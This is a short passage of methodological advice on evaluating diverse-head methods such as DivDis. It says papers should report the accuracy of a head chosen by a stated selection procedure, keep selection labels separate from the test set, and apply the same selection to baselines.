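A paper that reports the accuracy of the best head should also report the accuracy of the head picked by a stated procedure, averaged over many draws of the labels used for selection, to show what selection adds. Those labels must be separate from the test set, and the paper should say how many there were and whether they came from the target distribution. Better selection could raise accuracy by up to 25 points if the best head scores 85% and the chosen one 60%, but by only one point if they score 62% and 61%.

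The baselines need the same selection procedure as the diverse heads. The DivDis paper, for example, tested its procedure on an ordinary pair of models. A second useful baseline uses the same target labels to train a new final layer.
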